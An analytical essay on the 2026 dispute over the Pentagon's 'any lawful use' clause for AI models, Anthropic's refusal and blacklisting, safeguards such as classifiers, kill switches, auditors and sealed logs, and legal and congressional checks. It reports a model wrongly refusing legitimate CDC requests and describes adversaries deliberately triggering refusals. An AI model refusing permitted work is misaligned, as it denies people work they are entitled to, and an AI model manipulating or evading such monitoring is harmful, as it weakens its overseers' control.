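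The Decoder reports that the ministry's computing units have moved much of their work to Amazon and Google. Both companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel under a government programme called Nimbus, partly to keep official data out of foreign regulators' reach. A customer that fears losing a service will look for a supplier that is less able or willing to cut it off.

### When the model refuses

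Refusals trained into a model work even on a network the developer can't see, because every copy of the model has them. But the model, like a classifier, has to judge a request by its text, and it can mistake a legitimate request for a dangerous one.

That happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An epidemiologist's question about how an infection spreads can look much like an attacker's, and the model has no reliable way to check who is asking. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in the case against Anthropic. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

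The episode is good evidence that refusals go wrong in ordinary use, though poor evidence of bad faith. The CDC had time to report the problem and wait, but a unit under rocket fire would not.

Two error rates matter: how often the model helps with a forbidden request, and how often it refuses a permitted one. The phrase "minimal refusal rates", which the department wanted in OpenAI's contract and OpenAI says it rejected, doesn't distinguish between them. If one request in 100,000 crosses a red line, a perfect model, which would refuse 0.001% of requests, and a model that never refuses would both have minimal refusal rates. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The version of the contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked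 out the text, so outsiders can't tell what replaced the phrase.

### The switch that protects and the switch that fails

| Safeguard | What it can see | What it can stop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on Claude Gov | Nothing | New supply, once somebody reports a breach | Anthropic, with help from a court |
| Risk scores on Claude Gov | Each prompt | Nothing | Presumably the department or its contractor |
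| Refusal by the model | The request and the conversation before it | That request | The developer, until it delivers the model |
| OpenAI's cloud classifiers | Requests and answers | Single requests, or in principle the whole service | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's business records | Payments, storage volumes, staff messages | Nothing directly, but they can justify disabling a service | Microsoft |
| Journalists | Whatever insiders tell them | Nothing directly | Nobody in the contract |

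The safeguards that can stop the most also give a supplier the most power over its customer. In his memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so, and the district court accepted this when it rejected the sabotage claim. But without such means, Anthropic also could not enforce its red lines.

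OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using the model, which is much of the control that Michael feared. The department says it treats the two companies differently because it doesn't trust Anthropic. It may stop trusting OpenAI too, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars vendors from disabling systems, so OpenAI may have less power to intervene than it described in February.

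The department has good reasons to worry about a live block. If soldiers send a million lawful requests a day and the safeguards wrongly stop one in 10,000, that makes 100 failures a day. Most users will rephrase the question and lose a minute, but one may be asking where the rockets are coming from. An enemy that learned which phrases trigger a refusal could also cause failures on purpose, by putting those phrases into radio messages it expected the Americans to intercept and translate.

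A master switch has a similar weakness. In its talks with Anthropic, the department offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system, but only "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers saw as a loophole. thezvi agreed that the wording would let the department go without a switch, but said there was a legitimate reason to want that, since an enemy might gain control of the switch.

A developer can argue that a limit it is never allowed to enforce is only a request. After Microsoft's decision, Lawfare noted that companies as well as governments can now use "kill switches" against a surveillance programme, and that this power brings new responsibilities. A company that uses a kill switch wrongly may leave people in danger, and it will usually know less about the danger than the customer does.

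The conflict is less severe for surveillance than for weapons, because building files on thousands of people takes days or weeks. A monitor can flag a suspicious search without stopping it, so no soldier loses a tool in a fight. Someone can then examine the search the next morning, when most of the harm is still preventable.

It is better to enforce a limit on autonomous weapons before anyone uses the system, by checking what the model is connected to and refusing any link that passes its output straight to a weapon. A review the next morning is too late if the weapon has already killed the wrong people, and blocking the system in the middle of an attack may be just as dangerous. If a later safeguard does intervene, it should return the choice of target to an operator and leave the rest of the system running. Handing the choice to an operator wouldn't work on a ship under missile attack,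 because no operator could keep up, so a system of that kind needs an exemption agreed beforehand.

A developer whose only option is to terminate the whole contract will hesitate to do so over one unit's misconduct, and the department will expect it to hesitate. Microsoft's more limited step is a better model. A contract could let the developer suspend a single account or function, after giving the department notice and a chance to reply, while logistics, translation and other uses continued.

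### Auditors and sealed logs

An outside auditor could look for breaches without giving the developer access to secrets or a way to shut the system off during use. The auditor would have a security clearance, read a sample of the military's requests and tell both sides whether any broke the contract, without revealing the requests' content.

The auditor needs records that nobody has edited. A sealed log provides them with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a piece of data that changes if anyone alters the data. It works like this:

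1. The system records each request with the time, the account and the model's answer.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the new entry together with the previous fingerprint, so that each one depends on everything before it.
3. Every day the military sends the latest fingerprint to the developer, who can't read any requests from it.
4. When the auditor arrives, they recompute the fingerprints. If someone has deleted or changed an entry, the result no longer matches the one the developer holds.

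Finding a rare breach in such a log takes a lot of reading. If one request in 10,000 is a breach and the auditor reads 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 10%

A 95% chance of finding a breach would require reading about 30,000 requests. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Risk scores like those on Claude Gov could greatly reduce this work. If one in a hundred of the high-scoring requests were a breach, the auditor would need to read only about 300 of them for the same chance, which would take 25 hours. The department could allow this without letting Anthropic see any prompts. The scores would be little help against someone who had split a task into innocent-looking pieces, so the auditor should also read the full history of some accounts chosen at random.

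A sealed log proves that nobody changed its entries, but not that every request was entered. It therefore suits OpenAI's arrangement better, because all requests have to pass through the company's cloud. Where the military has its own copy of a model, someone could bypass the log, so the auditor would also have to inspect the installation. In either case, the log ends where the model's output leaves the system, so it wouldn't show what a drone did with coordinates the model supplied.

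Choosing the auditor is at least as hard as the mathematics. Covington's review for Microsoft is a useful precedent, but Microsoft chose the firm, the lawyers never saw the customer's data, and the public got only a short summary. The Pentagon's inspector general could see the data but belongs to the department. Some contract terms have AI companies forecast the risks of their own products, which Khlaaf, speaking to The Intercept, called a conflict of interest. She argued for independent assessment. An auditor would be more independent if both sides had to approve the appointment and neither could dismiss the auditor alone.

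The department would have to show classified logs to another outsider, and every extra reader could leak them. But it already lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside its commands, and an auditor who visits twice a year and can't switch anything off is a smaller risk to an operation than a company that can. The developer would give up the power to stop a breach as it happens, but would no longer have to rely on the press to learn of one.

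## Whether the law and the government's own rules are limit enough

Logs, auditors and classifiers help a developer enforce limits of its own. The Department of War's position is that a developer needs no such limits, because the law and the military's rules already exclude the uses that nobody should allow. The argument for an "any lawful use" clause has three premises:

1. The law already forbids the gravest uses. Soldiers may not attack civilians, whatever software suggests the target, and the Constitution restricts searches of Americans.
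2. Accountable institutions make the law. Voters can replace the president and members of Congress, and judges have to give reasons.
3. The military checks itself. Lawyers review new weapons, commanders answer for how their units use them, and inspectors general investigate abuses.

If all three are true, a vendor's limit either needlessly repeats the law or forbids something that accountable institutions have chosen to allow. The argument holds even if the law is flawed, as long as Congress, the courts and the department can find and correct its faults better than a vendor can.

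The word "needless" is puzzling, though. If the law already forbids mass surveillance, a clause that repeats the ban should add no new restriction, yet the department gave up a supplier rather than sign one. The department can answer that somebody has to interpret every clause, and that this one would give the vendor a say in what counts as surveillance. That is a fair reason to refuse, but it means the clause would do more than repeat the law.

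### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth turned the argument into purchasing policy on 9 January 2026. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued that day calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

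Most of the strategy is about speed. It includes some rules on testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" to remove, and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so a slow, careful force could lose to a faster one.

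Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) explains that, in practice, the clause requires a use of AI to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. But the strategy didn't repeal the older policies on human involvement, so commanders could disagree about which rules apply. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) warned contractors that the clause would conflict with ordinary acceptable-use policies, and that some companies might have to split their product lines.

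### What the other suppliers accepted

xAI agreed in February 2026 to supply Grok for classified systems, a few days before Anthropic's talks broke down. OpenAI signed on 27 February. Google had joined them by the time the department announced a larger group on 1 May, and all three had accepted "any lawful use", according to Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. A Reuters story carried in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* gives Google's wording as "any lawful government purpose".

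The May group also included Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. xAI is listed as SpaceX, which now owns it. The department described the terms for all eight companies as "lawful operational use".

Besides that phrase, OpenAI's contract has clauses on weapons and surveillance, and other suppliers may have negotiated clauses that haven't been published. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details beyond the phrase. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the department had offered any of them wording that it hadn't offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

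Some suppliers give up more than others by making the promise. According to Curry, the department gets models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but uses Amazon and Microsoft for infrastructure. A company that rents out servers usually has less influence over a targeting request than the company that trained the model, though Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 shows that infrastructure companies can enforce limits too.

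The department's eight agreements are good evidence that it can find suppliers who will accept its clause, but they do little to show that the law is a sufficient limit. The May announcement came two months after the department blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused the clause. According to a New York Times report cited by Warren, officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

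### What the law forbids

The law already prohibits the worst acts. The laws of war, including the rules of distinction and proportionality, apply to every weapon. An officer who knowingly bombs a working hospital commits a crime whether an AI model or a colleague suggested it, even if the supplier's contract doesn't forbid it.

The law treats the two uses in the Anthropic dispute differently. No law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren noted, citing the Congressional Research Service. The laws of war mostly govern attacks rather than machines. They require an attacker to take feasible precautions, which would rule out a weapon that its users know to be wildly inaccurate, but they set no maximum error rate. If a swarm mistakes a bus for a tank, its commander may have broken no law, provided the mistake was reasonable. Reliability, Anthropic's main concern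 about weapons, is therefore largely a matter of policy. In surveillance, agencies use the legal gap described earlier to buy records that they would need a warrant to demand.

Supporters of the clause can reply that where the law contains no ban, Congress has chosen not to impose one. Congress passes a defence bill every year and has known about the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, so it could have banned them. That argument is reasonable for weapons but less convincing for abilities that hardly existed when Congress last considered the matter. A failure to legislate is also weaker evidence of approval than a vote.

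The government's own lawyers are also the first to decide what "lawful" means, and they can be wrong for years. A secret court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. An ordinary appeals court examined the programme only after the contractor Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013, and ruled in 2015 that the statute didn't authorise it. Until then, a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had little ground for refusing to help.

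### Rules that a president can withdraw

The second premise describes statutes well, but presidents and defence secretaries wrote many of the specific limits on military AI and can withdraw them without a vote.

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied it and listed uses of AI that it prohibited for national security agencies. They included:

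- tracking people "based solely on their exercise of rights", such as free speech and assembly
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- issuing intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader
- removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The framework allowed a second group of uses, called "high-impact", if agencies met certain conditions. Before using AI to label someone a suspected terrorist, for example, an agency had to assess the risks in writing, test the system in a realistic setting and train its operators not to rely on it too much. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a condition for up to a year, and renew the waiver, but had to give written reasons and report the waiver to the head of the department within three days. The Pentagon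 and the intelligence community had to publish the number of waivers every year. The framework provided no waiver for the prohibited uses.

These rules would have had mixed results in several of the cases discussed earlier. They banned tracking only when it was based "solely" on protected activity, so a unit that kept files on protest organisers could have escaped the ban by claiming that it also cared about crowd safety. The rule on casualty estimates was still formally in force when the war with Iran began, but it did not by itself prevent the errors in Minab. The framework also included neither of Anthropic's red lines, since it left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 and did not forbid agencies to analyse purchased data in bulk.

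President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. The new memorandum replaces the list of prohibited acts with a bar on agencies using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

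As far as the law allows, agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring understood this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text doesn't explicitly mention usage limits, so a company that only asks for one in negotiations can argue that it has done nothing wrong.

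### The case for and against the change

The case for NSPM-11 begins with the government's reliance on technology it did not design and cannot replicate, which Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Buying from several companies, and making sure that none of them can switch a system off, is a sensible way to manage that reliance. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. It places responsibility on the chain of command, as experts in both parties had long recommended.

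It is also stricter than Trump's earlier AI policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, notes that it demands rigorous testing, which the administration's previous directives did not. The reviews it removed could also leave people unprotected while a tool that could warn a base of incoming rockets waited for a risk assessment.

The main objection is that the ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance forbids only what is already against the rules, and agencies that buy location data consider those purchases authorised and lawful. The framework that the memorandum's bans replaced described specific acts that an inspector could look for, so it is hard to accept the claim in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) that the new bans are among the clearest commitments to civil liberties in any American AI policy. The article also notes that the memorandum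 sets up no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the language on rights as "lip service".

Horowitz's own reservation was that holding people accountable works only if those in charge respect the other branches of government, and he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to do so.

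The ban on disabling systems may also weaken the controls that OpenAI relies on, because a classifier that blocks a request "prevents use" of the model. Nguyen reads the rule as allowing whatever the government knows about and approves. On that reading, OpenAI could keep its classifiers but might need permission to tighten them. On a stricter reading, approval matters only for modifications, and a supplier could not hold the power to block anything.

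Americans elected a new president, and he replaced his predecessor's rules with his own, which a defender of the second premise would call accountability. But NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which voters can't judge. Both documents state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a person whom an agency tracked in breach of either would have to rely on some other law. Biden's framework also lasted less than twenty months, and under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier's limits loosen whenever the government's do.

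### Whether a contract can hold the rules still

OpenAI says its contract avoids this problem because it refers to the laws and policies that exist today. Such a reference can be fixed or moving. A fixed reference names a text and its date, and the parties stay bound by that text even if the government later repeals it. A moving reference, such as "applicable law", binds them to the rules as they change.

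OpenAI's contract gives a date for the weapons directive but not for the "Department policy" on human control. Citing a surveillance law by name doesn't tie the contract to the version in force when it was signed. Congress has amended FISA many times, and the version of Section 215 that the NSA used for its phone-records programme dates from 2001. If a contract signed in 2000 had promised compliance with "the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978", few judges would have taken that to exclude later amendments. Executive Order 12333 is even easier to change, because the president can rewrite it alone.

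OpenAI could cite its public explanation as evidence of what the parties intended. The department could answer that the explanation is one side's account and that the contract's wording matters more.

Freezing a rule in a contract also preserves its weaknesses. A contract that fixed the whole 2023 directive would still let senior officials approve an autonomous weapon. Copying a specific prohibition into the contract would be safer. If, in February 2026, OpenAI had copied the framework's ban on tracking people for exercising their rights, the ban would have continued to bind the department after Trump repealed the framework in June. The two parties could still agree to remove it. They tightened the surveillance terms within days of signing, and they could later agree to loosen them.

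### What the checks inside government can stop

| Check | What it can examine | Whether it can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | Whether the weapon's expected use can comply with the laws of war | Yes, before the military buys or fields it |
| Commander | How the unit uses the system | Yes, within the unit, unless a superior overrules the commander |
| Inspector general | Records and staff, including classified material | No, but can recommend it |
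| Congress | Whatever the executive discloses or a committee can compel | Yes, by passing a law or refusing money |
| Courts | Cases that an affected person can bring | Yes, if a case reaches them |

In a legal review of a weapon, lawyers check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. They consider the weapon's normal use, not each later strike. An unfavourable opinion should end the purchase. But software that ranks targets isn't obviously a weapon, so it may never receive this review, and a general-purpose model has no single normal use for them to assess.

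Commanders can act fastest because they can tell their staff to stop using a tool the same day. The laws of war hold them responsible for crimes that they ordered or should have prevented, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But an honest mistake is seldom a crime. After the 2015 strike on the medical facility in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody for the mistaken 2021 strike in that country. Responsibility is also a weak safeguard when the commander can't detect the error, as the reports from Minab suggest.

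The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified records that developers and journalists never see, and could find out whether a unit had used a model to build files on Americans. The office publishes findings and makes recommendations, but can't order the unit to stop. The defense secretary can also halt some investigations on national security grounds if he tells Congress. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

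Courts can order the government to stop a practice, but only if someone shows that it harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government had collected their messages. People whose records an AI system had secretly combined would face the same difficulty.

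Congress has the most power but depends heavily on others for information. Warren gave Hegseth until 20 July to hand over the contracts with the eight companies and explain how the department checks targets that AI has suggested. A single senator can request answers, but compelling them usually takes a committee majority. Asking the companies directly became harder on 20 November, when Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House at once about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. Presidents have a legitimate interest in confidential advice, but the order lets the executive branch make the first decision about what its contractors may tell Congress.

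Another weakness of the third premise is that many of the military's internal reviews are required by policy rather than statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive them. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also takes part in the first review of any autonomous weapon. An official who wants to move faster therefore has a say in both that review and decisions about waiving other requirements.

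### Bills that would write limits into law

A statute would put a limit beyond the board's reach. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do this for some of the rules on weapons. The Republican majority accepted the draft, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and is described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also draws on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) covers that bill's provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force.

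The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that an inspector could check. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must record the data and logic it used to select targets. The military would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and the draft would make the existing senior reviews of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. It would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned using AI to choose those targets.

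These provisions fall short of Anthropic's red line. The committee encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and a swarm that hunts tanks could still pass the reviews. An operator would have to be able to intervene, so a swarm that nobody could recall would probably be illegal. The draft sets no minimum time for approving a target. It might also affect OpenAI's contract, because a law that required manual control as a fail-safe would help the company argue that the law "requires human control".

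The Pentagon's operational test office would test systems to confirm that they work against an enemy who adapts. The department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed the testing requirement and accepted the cut, there might be few people to enforce the requirement.

The draft does less about surveillance, where the law has the larger gap. Its protections are less specific than those in other Democratic bills, according to the Arms Control Association. Nguyen has urged Congress to write NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance into statute. That would make the ban harder to repeal, but it wouldn't settle whether an analyst may search purchased phone records. Congress would also have to specify which searches of lawfully acquired data are illegal.

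By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A bipartisan group of senators also proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reporting would help Congress learn how the military uses these models, but it would not forbid any use.

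A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a version that negotiators from both chambers have agreed on. The headings of its procurement and research titles cover autonomy for uncrewed vessels and changes to the test office, but not human judgment or the review of autonomous weapons. Rules on those subjects could appear in another title, so the negotiators may not have dropped them. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, so the Senate committee's limits were not yet law.

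### What the United States and China have said

Fear of falling behind China is a main reason for the Pentagon's hurry, so Washington would find it easier to keep a limit that both countries accepted. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would write the American side of that commitment into law.

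Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), called for keeping AI "always under human control".

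Bessent's word, "involved", is weaker than China's "control". An officer who approves a target every few seconds is involved in each decision, so Bessent's wording would not change the practice described in Iran. China's wording could go further, depending on what counts as control. Neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. An unwritten understanding between two presidents is not a law, so it would not narrow what a supplier has to allow under an "any lawful use" clause.

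## Whether a company may refuse a lawful military use

A supplier that thinks the law permits too much can refuse to sign an "any lawful use" clause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. President Trump and Secretary Hegseth saw the refusal as an attempt to take over decisions that belong to the government, while Anthropic saw it as a decision about what to sell. Who was right doesn't depend on whether the red lines were wise. People who share Anthropic's worries about surveillance may still not want a company to set the limit, and others may defend its right to turn a customer down even though they find those worries exaggerated.

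### The government's case

The government's first argument is democratic: voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, but they cannot remove Anthropic's board. In a post reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

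Anthropic accepted, in Amodei's February statement, that the department makes military decisions and private companies don't. But the department's authority over soldiers doesn't extend to its suppliers, and it remained free to build an autonomous weapon with another company's model. This argument is weaker for an AI developer than for a bootmaker, because only a few companies can train leading models. If all of them adopted the same limit, the country would have a weapons policy that no legislator had voted for. That hasn't happened so far, since eight companies accepted the department's terms.

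Hegseth also accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. The word is questionable, because a veto cancels a decision already made, while a customer knows about a usage limit before planning. If a truck can't cross deep water, the officer plans another route, and nobody would call that a veto by the manufacturer. The department can reply that "mass surveillance" has to be interpreted, unlike a truck's depth limit, which anyone can measure. If the supplier's interpretation counts, officers may have to check their plans with the supplier.

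The veto objection is therefore strongest against vague limits and limits that the supplier will waive by telephone. It is much weaker against a rule that officers can apply themselves, such as one requiring a named officer to approve each target, because the supplier then has no say in any particular attack.

The government's last argument is about uncertainty. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology puts operations at risk, even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. A unit that has planned an attack around a model can't find a substitute within ten minutes of a refusal. According to WFMD, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote in April that "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of its sensitive systems.

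Replacing Claude doesn't remove this risk, because every large language model sometimes fails or refuses unexpectedly. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. It could still argue that refusals based on a supplier's values are worse than ordinary errors. Ordinary errors occur across many kinds of tasks, so testers can estimate how common they are. Value-based refusals would cluster in operations the supplier finds objectionable, which may rarely appear in tests but may be urgent in war. This gives the department good reason to demand a full account of what a model will refuse, but not to fear a limit that exists only in the contract, because a contract clause can't make software stop working.

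### The developer's case

American companies can generally choose their customers and what they sell to them. Anthropic had a further reason to refuse, because dropping limits it considered essential would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But the Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs, and Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic.

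The existence of such a law partly supports the company, because the government would hardly need special powers to compel suppliers if they had no right to refuse. It is also unclear how much the Act could have achieved. An order might have overridden Anthropic's contract terms, but to remove refusals that come from Claude's training, the company's researchers would have had to train a different model, which is a larger demand than handing over an existing product.

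Anthropic also argued that it knows where its model fails. It told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in domestic surveillance it might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The department can accept this and still object that knowing about a defect justifies a warning but not a ban. A tyre manufacturer prints a maximum speed on the tyre but does not stop the driver from exceeding it. The department tests models itself and is better placed to compare a weapon's error rate with the danger of not having the weapon.

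The comparison with tyres leaves out civilians near a faulty weapon, who never agreed to the risk and have no chance to read the warning. This is a good reply on weapons but a weaker one on surveillance, where Claude could do more damage if it worked perfectly. Anthropic bases its red line on surveillance mainly on its view of what a democracy should allow, and its engineers have no more authority on that subject than other citizens.

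The company's remaining argument was that the department could use another supplier, as Hegseth said in February. But he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the department allowed 180 days to remove the software, so switching had drawbacks.

This argument has a deeper difficulty. A refusal is harmless to the government only if another company agrees to do the work, in which case the refusal hasn't prevented anything. A developer that finds mass surveillance intolerable should hope that its competitors refuse too. If they all did, the government would have no other supplier, and the argument would no longer apply.

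Anthropic could answer that people may decline to take part in something they can't prevent, the way many doctors refuse to assist at executions. If every leading developer refused, Congress could still pass a law to compel them. The government would then have to defend the use in public before it got the model, which is more democratic than deciding it in a contract that voters can't read.

### Declining, limiting and intervening

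These arguments differ in force depending on when and how a company refuses.

Declining a sale is the easiest refusal to defend, because the military knows from the start that it won't have the product and plans without it. Even the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal, accepts that a company may turn business down. Refusal is harder to defend in an emergency when only one company has a model that works. In that case, the Defense Production Act is a better remedy than punishing the company.

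Limiting use by contract is defensible if the customer understood the limit when it agreed. The district court noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department praised the company and gave it a high-level security clearance. That acceptance makes it hard to describe the restrictions as a seizure of power.

The developer's position weakens as the customer comes to depend on the product. A limit that causes no trouble in a pilot project may be very inconvenient once thousands of people use the model every day. Claude's terms also reached the military through contractors, so an officer could rely on the model without having seen the terms. A developer that wants to limit use fairly should set few limits, write them so that an officer can apply them, and give the customer enough time to leave.

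**Intervening during an operation** is the hardest kind of refusal to justify. The developer would be acting on only some of the facts, and soldiers who had relied on the model would have no time to adapt. Only something as clear as an atrocity in progress could justify it, and a developer would rarely know enough to be sure one was happening. Anthropic could not intervene in Claude Gov, and Amodei wrote that the company had never "attempted to limit use of our technology in an ad hoc manner".

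Refusals that a developer trains into a model don't fit neatly into this scheme. The developer decides on them months before delivery, but they take effect while someone is using the model. If the developer lists the refusals and the customer can test them, they resemble contract terms. Undisclosed refusals are more like interventions, because the soldier who encounters one gets no warning. The judges in Washington gave trained refusals a lot of weight, while the judge in California focused on whether Anthropic could interfere after delivery.

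### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on 3 March 2026. Congress passed the older one in 2010 to protect the military's most sensitive computer systems. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies more widely across federal agencies. Challenges to designations under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

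| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect on the technology | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its use | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use |
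| Notice to the supplier | The statute doesn't require any in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld by two votes to one (25 September) |

An American company that argues openly about a contract is plainly "any person", the 2018 law's term, but not obviously "an adversary", the older law's term. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger under the older law as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 wording therefore gave the government an easier case, though both laws list sabotage first.

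### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case went on. She wrote that punishing a company for criticising the government's position in the press was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Her order didn't require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. She also noted that the government had never before applied the supply-chain risk label to a domestic company, according to an extract in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

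In her final judgment of 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same even without the speech.

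Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' own statements. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of a "master class in arrogance". Emil Michael wrote, in the four-page memorandum that contained the department's whole analysis, that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have treated a silent refusal the same way. Lin wasn't persuaded, partly because government lawyers said the department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. On that account, signing the contract would not have protected the company.

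Lin also found no basis for expecting sabotage. On 17 March, Michael had said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, in his next declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future versions. The department decides when to install a new version and tests it first. The department's remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company, but Lin held that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on terms. She added that the 2010 law deals with covert acts, not with positions stated openly in a negotiation.

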